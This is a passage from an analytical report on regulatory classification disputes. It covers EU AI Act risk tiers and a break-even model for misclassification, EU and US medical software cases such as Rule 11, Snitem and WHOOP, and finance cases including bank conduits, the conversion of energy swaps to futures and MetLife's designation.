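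Legislators included this grace period because, without it, a manufacturer might have to certify the second half of a production run but not the first. However, a company that rushes a single sale to a friendly customer gets years of relief for a product that is just as risky as one launched a month later.

The value of the grace period for software depends on how much the provider can change without losing the exemption. Recital 39 first requires the design to remain "unchanged" and then refers to "any significant change", while Article 111(2) mentions only significant changes. The article prevails, so minor updates should be safe. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one is less clearly safe. A cautious provider might keep an old model in service to protect its exemption, even if the new one made fewer mistakes about applicants. Competition limits this, because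 few customers will keep paying for software that doesn't improve. The grace period does not exempt systems from the bans.

### Changing the category itself

Companies can also try to persuade legislators to move the boundary between categories. Unlike arbitrage, this lobbying happens at least partly in public, its result applies to competitors as well, and elected politicians have to approve it. It is also safer for the company, because once legislators have moved a product to a lighter category, no authority can reclassify it.

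The clearest recent change of category is the move of machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Under the 2024 Act, the maker of an industrial robot whose AI system stops the arm when someone comes near would have had to meet the high-risk requirements directly, as well as machinery law. Since the Omnibus, almost none of the AI Act applies directly to such a robot. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

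The case for the transfer is that it removed duplication. The Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment of machine-learning components that perform safety functions, so the robot's maker would have had to show much the same thing under two laws. Recital 42 gives this as a reason, stating that applying both "might lead to overlaps". *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendments, describes the protection as "relocated" rather than lost.

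But in recital 37 of the same regulation, EU legislators write that the AI Act complements the product safety laws "without duplicating them". The two recitals are compatible if the requirements differ and only the paperwork overlaps. In that case, legislators could have used a smaller remedy. New Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties where a Section A law protects people at least as well, and medical devices will go through that process. For machinery, legislators removed nearly all the duties, then asked the Commission to rebuild them.

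The rebuilt version will also omit some of the AI Act's provisions. The Commission has to carry over the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but the list does not include Article 26, which sets duties for deployers. Employers do have separate duties under workplace safety law. The AI Act's fines no longer apply to these machines either, so penalties will depend on machinery law. If the Commission finishes on time and the new requirements are as strict as the old ones, the transfer will mostly have saved paperwork. If it is late, as it was with the classification guidelines, robot makers will have a lighter regime by default.

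### When claiming the lower tier pays

A simple model shows when a provider would gain by claiming a lower tier. Let S be the saving from avoiding the high-risk duties, p the chance that an authority reclassifies the system, F the fine, and C the cost of correcting the product afterwards. Claiming the lower tier pays if

S > p × (F + C)

The break-even chance of reclassification is therefore S / (F + C). If the real chance is lower, a provider that cares only about money will claim the lower tier.

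The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes an estimate for S from a study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. A firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. These figures are only a rough guide because the final Act differs from the proposal the study examined.

Much of the cost seems to come from the quality management system, the set of procedures a provider must have for design, testing and record-keeping. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A company pays this in full only if it has no such system already.

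That condition was disputed in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had quality management, so counting its cost would be "misleading". Both sides may have been right about different companies. A medical device maker probably has most of the procedures already and would save little by avoiding the high-risk tier. A three-year-old recruitment startup may have none, which gives it a stronger reason to avoid the tier.

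The maximum fine depends on the size of the company. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) gives it as €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but under Article 99(6) the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies, which include nearly all firms with 50 employees. The Omnibus kept that rule and extended it to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, this cut the maximum from €15 million to €3 million.

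The table shows the break-even chance for a 50-person firm that receives the highest possible fine. In the third column, the firm withdraws the product after reclassification and has no correction costs. In the fourth, it keeps the product and pays the full first-year cost late, so C equals S.

| Annual turnover | Highest fine | Break-even chance if it withdraws the product | Break-even chance if it corrects the product |
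|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | None: claiming the lower tier always pays | 59–68% |
| €10 million | €300,000 | 72% at the low cost estimate; none at the high one | 42–52% |
| €20 million | €600,000 | 36–53% | 26–35% |

For a firm with a turnover below €7.2 million, the highest fine is less than even the low estimate of the saving. If the firm could drop the product when caught, it would gain financially even if it were certain to be caught. If it wants to keep selling the product, it is deterred mainly by having to comply later.

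The lower cap is responsible for much of this. If the €15 million maximum applied to the firm with a turnover of €5 million, a reclassification chance of about 2% would deter it. But that fine would be three times its annual turnover, and legislators had good reason not to threaten startups with bankruptcy over a classification mistake. Making compliance cheaper is gentler, and in the fourth column, halving the cost lowers the break-even chance exactly as much as doubling the fine. The 2024 Act already let small and medium-sized firms simplify their technical documentation. The Omnibus also extends simplified quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies.

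The calculation also assumes that reclassification always brings the maximum fine, which is unlikely. In paragraph 117 of its draft, the European Commission connects penalties to misclassification meant to circumvent the rules. A provider with a defensible written argument may only have to correct its system after a review under Article 80. If correction costs no more than compliance would have cost at the start, that provider loses nothing by trying the lower tier first, since at worst it pays for compliance later.

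### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is probably lost sales. An authority can require corrective action, and the firm loses sales while its product is off the market. If the firm with a turnover of €5 million also lost €500,000 in sales, its break-even chance would fall from 59–68% to 25–33%. However, each further year in the lower tier increases the saving, because the firm also avoids the annual upkeep costs.

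Customers can give providers reasons for or against choosing a lower tier. A large employer may refuse to buy recruitment software without the high-risk paperwork, in which case the provider gains nothing from the lower tier. The Commission encourages deployers to check the EU database before they buy an exempt system. But exemption also frees deployers from their own high-risk duties, so some customers, such as a supermarket chain that would rather not train staff to oversee the software, will prefer a supplier that claims it.

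Fleischer's list of constraints on arbitrage, as summarised by CLS Blue Sky Blog, includes legal, professional, ethical and political limits. It also includes transaction costs, as when a provider has to give up its best sales pitch to keep its description consistent. A lawyer may refuse to sign off on a weak classification, and many founders would rather follow the law than calculate the odds of getting caught. The model is therefore better at showing where the temptation is strongest than at predicting how many companies will give in.

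### Evidence before the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Companies cannot save money by avoiding them before then, so their current conduct can at most show how they are preparing.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe found that private funding of German AI startups does not yet differ by risk tier. This may be an indirect sign that investors expect the startups to end up in a lower tier, but investors may also consider compliance costs small or not have thought about them. The institute warns that the finding is purely descriptive, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The institute also advises investors to take compliance costs into account when they value a company. If they do, a startup's tier will affect its valuation as well as its expenses, giving founders another reason to prefer a lower tier.

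Product redesigns would also be ambiguous evidence. The institute recommends that startups classify their products early to avoid expensive changes later, and a company that drops a ranking feature as a result is doing what the law is meant to encourage. To detect arbitrage, researchers would have to compare what a product does with how its provider describes it, before and after the rules apply. They could start now by saving the websites and manuals of recruitment and credit-scoring tools. If the descriptions change in late 2027 but the software doesn't, that would be fairly good evidence of arbitrage.

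## Classification disputes over medical software

Medical software has a longer record of classification disputes than AI law does. That record includes a court ruling, official guidance and a public quarrel between a regulator and a manufacturer. In the EU, an app's class under medical device law can also decide its tier under the AI Act, because medical devices are among the regulated products on the Act's product route.

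### Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes, from lowest to highest risk: I (wheelchairs, for example), IIa (hearing aids), IIb (ventilators) and III (pacemakers). Manufacturers can usually declare for themselves that a class I device complies with the law, but a notified body must first assess devices in class IIa or above.

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the Regulation, deals with software in three parts:

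- Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
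- All other software is in class I.

If more than one rule fits, the strictest applies. Software for detecting melanoma can therefore be in class III even if the scanner it controls is only in class IIa.

Under the directive that the Regulation replaced, most stand-alone software was in class I. How much of it can stay there depends on how broadly one reads the first part of Rule 11. The main official guidance is MDCG 2019-11, a non-binding document from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of representatives of all member states. The group issued a revised version on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications in it but no substantive changes.

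MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), a May working draft of that revision, takes the broad view. The group writes that the phrase about informing decisions describes how all medical software works, so the first part of the rule is "generally applicable" to all of it. That leaves almost no software in class I, yet the group gives two examples of it, an app that calculates fertile days for users who want to conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have trouble communicating.

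The fertility app's class also depends on its stated purpose. If the company sells the same calculation as a way to avoid pregnancy, the app moves to class IIb, because a separate rule puts contraceptives in that class.

### A headache app in four classes

Suppose a startup sells an AI app for people with recurring headaches. Users answer questions about each attack, and the app reports how closely their symptoms match those of migraine. The startup advises users to show the report to a doctor.

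The startup wants the app in class I. It could argue that the doctor makes the diagnosis after examining the patient, and that the app only organises what the patient would have said anyway. On this reading, information is "used to take decisions" only if the decision is based on it. The startup could add that the last part of Rule 11 has to cover some medical software, or legislators would not have written it.

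A regulator could reply that a doctor who reads "strong match for migraine" will take it into account, and that Rule 11 does not require the decision to rest on the software alone. MDCG's interpretation supports this, since it covers software that only estimates someone's risk of developing a disease. The regulator has the better argument. Unlike MDCG's two class I examples, a report on how well someone's symptoms fit a disease has little purpose except to inform a diagnosis.

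It is less clear how far above class I the app belongs. A sudden severe headache can signal bleeding in the brain. If the app reports a match for migraine and the user stays at home, the user could die, so the literal wording of Rule 11 would put the app in class III. MDCG avoids many such results in two ways. It applies the higher classes only where serious harm is "reasonably likely", a condition not in Rule 11. It also provides a table, based on work by an international forum of regulators, that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the information. If migraine is a non-serious condition, the table puts the app in class IIa. If it is serious and the app counts as diagnosing it, the app is in class IIb, where MDCG also puts an app that scores depression.

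The classification table in the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) guidance is more lenient than Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which puts software in class III if the decisions it informs may cause death. For example, the MDCG puts software that ranks chemotherapy options in class IIa because it only "informs" treatment, although the wrong chemotherapy can kill a patient. The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could follow the rule instead.

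| How the headache app is read | Device class | Notified body | AI Act product route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only organises symptoms | I | No | Not high-risk |
| It informs the diagnosis of a non-serious condition | IIa | Yes | High-risk |
| It diagnoses a serious condition | IIb | Yes | High-risk |
| It could miss a fatal haemorrhage | III | Yes | High-risk |

The last column follows from Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which applies only to products that need an outside assessment. If the startup wins the argument for class I, it avoids both the notified body and high-risk status on the product route. If it loses, it needs a notified body now and has to meet the high-risk duties from August 2028. A single dispute over the words "used to take decisions" therefore settles two tiers, and a company close to the boundary saves twice by staying below it. (The AI Act's other categories still apply.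 A class I app for emergency triage, like the triage chatbot, could be high-risk as a listed use.)

Reliable figures are hard to find on how many products Rule 11 has moved out of class I and how often countries or notified bodies disagree. One reason is that the change is incomplete. Software that was in class I under the old directive can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer meets certain conditions and does not significantly change its design or purpose. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. OpenRegulatory, which sells quality management software for regulatory compliance, wrote in a 2025 newsletter that the class I situation was "a mess" in 2020–2022 and still is. The company has some interest in saying so, but the conflict between the group's broad reading and its own examples gives the claim some support.

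### Snitem and the meaning of "medical device"

Rule 11 applies only to software that qualifies as a medical device. The leading case on that question is Snitem (C-329/16), which began with a company that wanted its software to be classed as a medical device.

Philips France sold software for anaesthesia and intensive care. According to Agence Europe's *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices*, it helped doctors prescribe by using a patient's data to detect side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses. France required such software to go through a national procedure. Philips and Snitem, the medical technology trade association, objected that some of it already carried the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. They argued that a second procedure obstructed free trade in those products, as reported in Fieldfisher's *Update on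 e-health*.

The manufacturers won. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice considered both the software's purpose and how it acts. The purpose must be specifically medical, but it is enough for one function to have such a purpose. Garnier's *Why the EU Considers Prescription Support Software a Medical Device* summarises the test as whether a function uses data about a particular patient, for instance to detect contraindications. Software that checks the warnings in a drug's leaflet against the patient's record is a medical device, but software that only displays them is not. The second condition was easier for the manufacturers to meet, because software does not have to act directly on the human body. Once it has the CE marking, a member state cannot also require its own certification, as Agence Europe's *Court says medical prescription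 support software are medical devices* reports.

The test for whether software is a medical device does not consider the risk of harm. A faulty staff-planning program could leave a ward without nurses, but MDCG does not count staff planning as a medical purpose, so the program is not a device. Risk matters only later, when the manufacturer determines the device's class. Under the AI Act's listed-use route, providers similarly check first whether a use is on the list and then whether the exemption applies.

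The Court also considered software with several modules. Only the modules with a medical purpose are devices, and the manufacturer has to identify where they begin and end. A hospital can therefore buy a single package containing a prescription checker that is a regulated device and a billing module that is not.

MDCG's 2025 draft limits how far a manufacturer can take this. If a non-medical function is essential to the medical one, the manufacturer must include it when assessing safety and performance. That can include the screens of an unregulated platform through which doctors use a medical add-on. The draft guidelines on the AI Act go further with their rule against splitting a system into modules. Under that rule, a provider of recruitment software could not safely rely on Snitem to keep a CV parser out of the high-risk tier if the parser feeds a ranking tool.

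### How the EU settles these disputes

If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about the class of a device, the dispute goes to the national authority where the manufacturer is based, under Article 51 of the Medical Device Regulation. If the notified body is in another country, that authority must consult its counterpart there before deciding. It then informs the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Commission of its decision. Others can get the decision on request, but the authority does not have to publish it, which makes past disputes harder to count or learn from.

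Manufacturers can choose among notified bodies, so a manufacturer that disagrees with one body's view might try another. The Regulation makes this harder by barring manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. A manufacturer must also tell the second body about any application that the first refused or that the manufacturer withdrew before a decision.

The Article 51 procedure works poorly at the boundary that matters most for the AI Act, between class I and class IIa, which determines whether an app needs an outside assessor. A startup that puts its headache app in class I has no notified body to disagree with, so a dispute begins only if a national authority happens to look at the app or if a competitor, customer or patient complains. The procedure is better suited to disputes over IIa or IIb, where an outside assessor is already involved.

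National authorities can also disagree with each other. Under the Helsinki procedure, an authority that is unsure about a borderline product describes it to the others and asks for their views. The results can go into a shared, non-binding manual. For a binding answer, a member state can ask the Commission to decide whether a product is a medical device (Article 4) or which class it belongs to (Article 51). The Commission has to consult the MDCG first, and can also act on its own initiative.

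### The proposed reform

In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising Rule 11, partly to let more low-risk software stay in class I. The same proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, a separate measure, moved machinery to Section B in July 2026 but left medical devices in Section A. The current Rule 11 and its link to the AI Act stay in force unless Parliament and the Council adopt the December proposal.

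Moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I would weaken the link between device class and AI Act duties, because any high-risk duties for a class IIa headache app would have to come through device law. If the startup won its argument for class I, it would still avoid paying for a notified body, but it would save much less on AI Act compliance.

It could also reverse some incentives, so that a manufacturer might prefer a higher medical class, much as Philips preferred to be a device manufacturer in Snitem. A class I app that triages emergency patients would still be high-risk as a listed use, with all the duties that follow. The manufacturer of a similar class IIa app could argue that the app belongs under Section B, where most of those duties do not apply directly. Legislators could prevent this by stating which route prevails when a medical device is also on the list.

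### Decision support in the United States

In the United States, much of the argument is about whether software is a device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that helps health professionals make decisions, if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
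2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that interpreted these criteria as requiring software to offer several options. It reasoned that a program with only one answer directs a doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics thought this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment.

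The FDA gave way on enforcement in January 2026 but did not change its reading of the law. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion and is still a device. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate". Developers will therefore be the first to judge whether their own products meet that condition.

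The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where its leniency ends:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Producing the findings by analysing the image |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |

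Urgency explains the first and third pairs. The agency reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to consider anything else, so a doctor in an emergency cannot really review the basis for a recommendation. The second pair comes from the ban on analysing images. That criterion also depends on how often a device takes a measurement. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and the FDA concedes that the two lie on a continuum.

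The headache app would not qualify in its present form, because this exclusion does not cover decision support for patients. The startup could redesign it so that doctors enter the symptoms and see a ranked list of possible diagnoses with the reasons for each. If the app reported only "migraine", its status would depend on whether other diagnoses were highly improbable, which is partly what the doctor is trying to find out.

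The agency issued the new guidance on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency had not asked for public comment on the 6 January version, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. A later commissioner could reverse the policy in the same way, and the software would still be a device under the statute.

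### WHOOP and the blood-pressure feature

The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The best-known dispute over that exclusion involves Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that the fitness wristband maker WHOOP introduced in May 2025. After a user calibrates the wristband once with an ordinary cuff, the feature estimates their blood pressure each morning from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep.

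The FDA met WHOOP twice that month, then sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) on 14 July. The agency argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever purpose the company claims. It pointed to a gauge that coloured the readings green, yellow and orange, and to WHOOP's advertising of "medical-grade" insights. Disclaimers did not change its view, because some users were monitoring their hypertension with the feature anyway. The agency also did not consider the feature low-risk, because a falsely low reading may reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay treatment, which can lead to a stroke or heart attack.

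WHOOP replied publicly that its blood pressure feature was for wellness and helped people understand how their bodies respond to training, stress and poor sleep. It compared the feature to tracking breathing rate, which wristbands commonly do without clearance, and said the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. The company rejected the agency's assessment in a formal response on 4 August, as The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025) reports, and refused to switch the feature off.

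Both sides had reasonable arguments. Doctors also use heart rate to diagnose disease, and the FDA has long let wellness products measure it, so an "inherent association" with diagnosis cannot by itself make a product a medical device. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) criticised the agency for departing from the practice of judging a product by its maker's claims. But US rules also let the agency infer a product's intended use from its design, and a company that advertises "medical-grade" readings on a colour-coded gauge has given users a reason to treat them as medical.

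On 6 January 2026, the FDA changed its position. Its *General Wellness* (2026) allows non-invasive wellness products to show blood pressure if they meet several conditions. Manufacturers must validate any values that look like clinical ones, and cannot refer to diseases or diagnostic thresholds or claim that a product is medical grade. One permitted example is a wristband that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which is very similar to WHOOP's product.

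The FDA closed the case on 17 June with its *Closeout Letter* (2026). It cited the new guidance and changes that WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, but it did not describe the changes, so it is hard to tell whether they or the guidance mattered more. The letter covers only the modified version. The FDA wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements, and did not concede that the feature was never a device.

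SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP kept the feature running throughout, although many experts had told the company that its only option was to remove it. It would be risky for other companies to conclude from this one case that they should hold out until the policy changes, because the agency had threatened seizure, an injunction and fines, and a smaller company might not have been able to bear that risk for eleven months.

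### What carries over to AI rules

In both the WHOOP dispute and the one over general-purpose assistants under the AI Act, a regulator infers a purpose from what a product can obviously do. The FDA could rely on a rule that mentions design, but the AI Act's definition of intended purpose does not mention it, so the Commission has a weaker basis for the same argument.

The FDA's fourth criterion could be useful in Europe. Providers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption often point to a person who checks the software's output. The FDA considers whether a doctor can do this properly. It recommends telling doctors which inputs the software used, how its developers tested it and what information is missing for the patient, and it also considers how much time they have. Market surveillance authorities could ask the same about a benefits official or a recruiter. They could then distinguish a real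 review from automatic approval, although a system that profiles people would still not qualify for the exemption.

The outcome of the WHOOP case would be harder to reproduce under the AI Act. The FDA could keep classifying the feature as a device without enforcing the device rules, a power the Cures Act expressly preserves. The Commission cannot waive the AI Act's high-risk duties in its guidelines. National authorities could give some cases low priority, but a provider could not rely on that in another member state.

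Tests can also settle part of a medical dispute, an advantage that many AI disputes lack. WHOOP could compare its blood-pressure estimates with clinical readings, and the FDA made such validation a condition of its new policy. The provider of a recruitment tool can check whether the software read a CV correctly, but nobody can measure how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

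## Classification disputes in finance

In finance, firms have moved whole markets from one legal category to another, whereas a dispute over a medical app usually concerns one product. Researchers can often measure how much money moved and identify who lost it.

*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) describes how rules that actually constrain firms put them at a disadvantage to competitors just outside the rules, so business moves to those competitors. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report that Goodhart co-wrote, explains how this can make a crisis worse. In good times, investors prefer the higher returns on the unregulated side, and regulated firms set up affiliates there. In a crisis, investors rush back to the protected side, and the unprotected firms have to sell assets quickly.

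In the early 1970s, small "fringe" banks outside the main controls provided much of Britain's property lending. They collapsed with the property market in late 1973, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones. Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979.

Business moving across a regulatory boundary is not always bad. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a large office project in London, British bank regulators were relieved because any losses would fall on other countries' banks. The danger is greater when business moves outside the boundary but its risk remains inside.

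### Conduits that kept the risk at the bank

Before 2007, large banks put mortgages and other assets into conduits, separate companies set up for the purpose. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied almost all of them. A typical conduit bought assets that would pay out over three to five years, and paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper. This was debt that it usually had to repay within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The buyers, mainly money market funds, considered the paper safe because the bank guaranteed it.

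The bank's capital requirement depended on the category of the guarantee. US regulators treated a "credit" guarantee, which covers losses on the assets, like a loan on the bank's own books. They required no capital for a "liquidity" guarantee, under which the bank pays only if the assets are not in default. Banks then defined "default" so that the paper would almost always fall due before the assets met the definition. A liquidity guarantee written this way covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee.

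After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, having hidden debts in vehicles similar to bank conduits, American accounting standard-setters told banks to bring conduits back onto their balance sheets. But in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently excluded those assets from the main capital calculation and set the capital charge for a liquidity guarantee at a tenth of the normal rate. For $100 million of ordinary loans, a bank needed about $8 million of capital if it held them itself and $0.8 million if it guaranteed a conduit that held them.

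That difference made the business profitable. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding full capital cost about 0.40% of the assets a year (8% capital times an extra return of 5% for shareholders). Conduits earned roughly 0.10%, judging by the two banks whose figures the paper cites. On these figures, a bank would have lost 0.30% a year with full capital but made about 0.06% with a tenth of it.

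The market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital.

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began to refuse new asset-backed commercial paper. By December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. The banks' guarantees worked as written, and no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted in 2007 or 2008. Only 2.5% of all the paper defaulted, under weaker types of guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors, mostly commercial banks, lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors about $2 billion to $5 billion. Nobody published the true loss rates, so the estimates assume losses of 5% to 15%.

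It seems fairly clear that banks used conduits to avoid capital rules. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees, but not of conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways. But the market also stopped growing while American rule-makers were considering stricter treatment, and began growing rapidly again after the 2004 exemption.

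Much of this did not show up in the banks' regulatory ratios. Conduits reduced the assets that counted towards the main ratio, so it looked stable. The simple ratio of equity to total assets was a better sign of which banks were short of capital, because banks were not adjusting it to meet a rule.

### Energy swaps that became futures over a weekend

A power company worried about gas prices can use a swap, in which it pays a fixed price each month and receives the market price in return. It could get much the same protection from a series of futures, which are standard exchange-traded contracts that fix a price for a later date. In *Regulation Through Substitution as Policy Tool*, Rosenberg and Massari consider the two economically equivalent and attribute the differences in cost to regulation.

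For about a decade, swaps were the cheaper choice because Congress had left them largely unregulated. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed clearing, reporting and registration rules on them. In clearing, a central institution stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults.

The exchange operator IntercontinentalExchange (2012), known as ICE, announced in July 2012 that it would turn its cleared energy swaps into futures because, it said, the new rules would make swaps costlier and more complex, "both in absolute terms and relative to" futures. Osipovich, in *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives*, reports that about 800 contracts changed category on 15 October 2012. Rennison, in *Brokers lift the lid on swaps-to-futures confusion at Ice*, describes how the swaps traders held on Friday had become futures by Monday. By January 2013,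 former swaps made up 52% of ICE's trading volume in energy futures.

Litan (2013), in *Futurization of Swaps*, called the move from swaps to futures regulatory arbitrage. Litan argued that Congress would hardly have ordered elaborate swap rules if it had wanted traders to leave for futures. Firms dealing in more than $8 billion of swaps would have to register as swap dealers, a duty that futures traders did not have. Exchanges could also set a low minimum size for "block trades", which traders arrange privately by telephone, so the new futures might be as opaque as the old swaps. Litan worked for Bloomberg, which arranged swap trades and disclosed that it was not a disinterested party.

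The finance professor Duffie (2013), in a reply with the same title, welcomed the change. Duffie thought that standard products with many buyers and sellers belong on exchanges, and that they had stayed off them partly because a few large dealers profited from opaque prices. Futures must be cleared, whereas the swap rules had so many exemptions that Duffie doubted much more than 60% of standard swaps and similar contracts would ever be cleared. Litan also objected to the lower margins (deposits against losses) that traders put up for futures. Duffie replied that lower margins make sense for a contract that an exchange can sell off quickly.

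Clearing and margins explain little about the ICE contracts, though. The contracts were already cleared as swaps, and Rennison reports that their margin requirements stayed the same. ICE had promised customers that the transition would "largely preserve existing methods of transacting". The switch mainly changed the rules for the people trading the contracts, which makes it avoidance in the ordinary sense.

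The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversaw both the swap and futures markets, was less concerned about the shift from swaps to futures than one might expect. Its chairman, Gensler (2013), in *Chairman Gary Gensler's Opening Remarks at CFTC Roundtable*, called some realignment "the natural order of things" now that both markets had comprehensive rules. Chilton (2013), a CFTC commissioner, thought in *Futurization and Swapification* that some standard swaps should always have been futures, but worried that traders would bring the swap market's opaque habits with them. Chilton added that the agency's delay in finishing its rules for swap trading platforms had contributed to the shift.

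The conversion avoided the stricter rules, but the result was close to what regulators wanted. It did less damage than the conduits could do because the lighter category still had clearing, margins and a supervisor. Rosenberg and Massari conclude that an agency that regulates both categories can influence where firms go by adjusting the cost of each. They warn that the effects vary by rule and by customer, and that some rules could even push traders from futures into swaps.

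### MetLife and the list of dangerous firms

Dodd-Frank also created a category for firms that regulators designate individually. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can designate a nonbank company if its "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. The company then comes under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards. By 2014 the council had designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. Only MetLife challenged its designation in court (Paul, Weiss, 2016).

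In March 2016, Judge Collyer rescinded MetLife's designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). According to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016), the judge ruled against MetLife on eligibility, accepting that it did enough financial business to be designated, but found the process "fatally flawed".

There were three grounds. First, Collyer found that the council's published guidance required it to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. The council instead assumed MetLife's distress and examined only what would follow. It gave no reasons for changing its approach because it denied having done so. The second ground concerned the harm that distress would cause. Midpage's case summary *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* describes MetLife's argument that the council had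 added up other firms' gross exposures to the company without projecting what they would actually lose. A bank that had lent MetLife $1 billion against good collateral, for example, might lose little if the company failed.

The third ground was the cost of designation, which the council argued has nothing to do with whether a company is dangerous. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the judge answered that an agency that ignores costs cannot know whether it is doing more harm than good. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency.

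The first two grounds are sensible. A regulator that designates firms should apply its published criteria or explain why it has changed them, and it should describe how the harm would happen and roughly how large it would be. The ground on costs is more debatable. A company can calculate its compliance costs precisely, but nobody can say with much confidence how far its designation lowers the chance of a crisis, so comparing the two will tend to favour the company even when the designation is justified. The vulnerability test has a similar weakness, since a large insurer may look healthy until shortly before it fails.

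The ruling came from a trial court. The government appealed, but the parties dropped the case in 2018 before an appeals court reviewed the ruling. By the end of that year, the council had released the other three companies as well. GE Capital earned its release by selling most of its business. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* had recommended offering any firm on such a list this way off it. In 2019 the council committed to weighing costs and the likelihood of distress before designating a firm, but it withdrew both commitments in 2023.

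European regulators are not bound by any of this, but EU law also requires them to give reasons and act proportionately. The Commission can itself place a specific general-purpose AI model in the systemic-risk tier. If it did so using unpublished criteria, or described what the model can do without explaining how that would lead to harm, the provider could bring a challenge much like MetLife's.

### One token in two categories

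Ripple Labs sold XRP, a digital token, to finance its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in December 2020, arguing that Ripple should have registered the sales as securities. The dispute was about whether the sales met the *Howey* test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1946. Under this test, a deal is an "investment contract", and so a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

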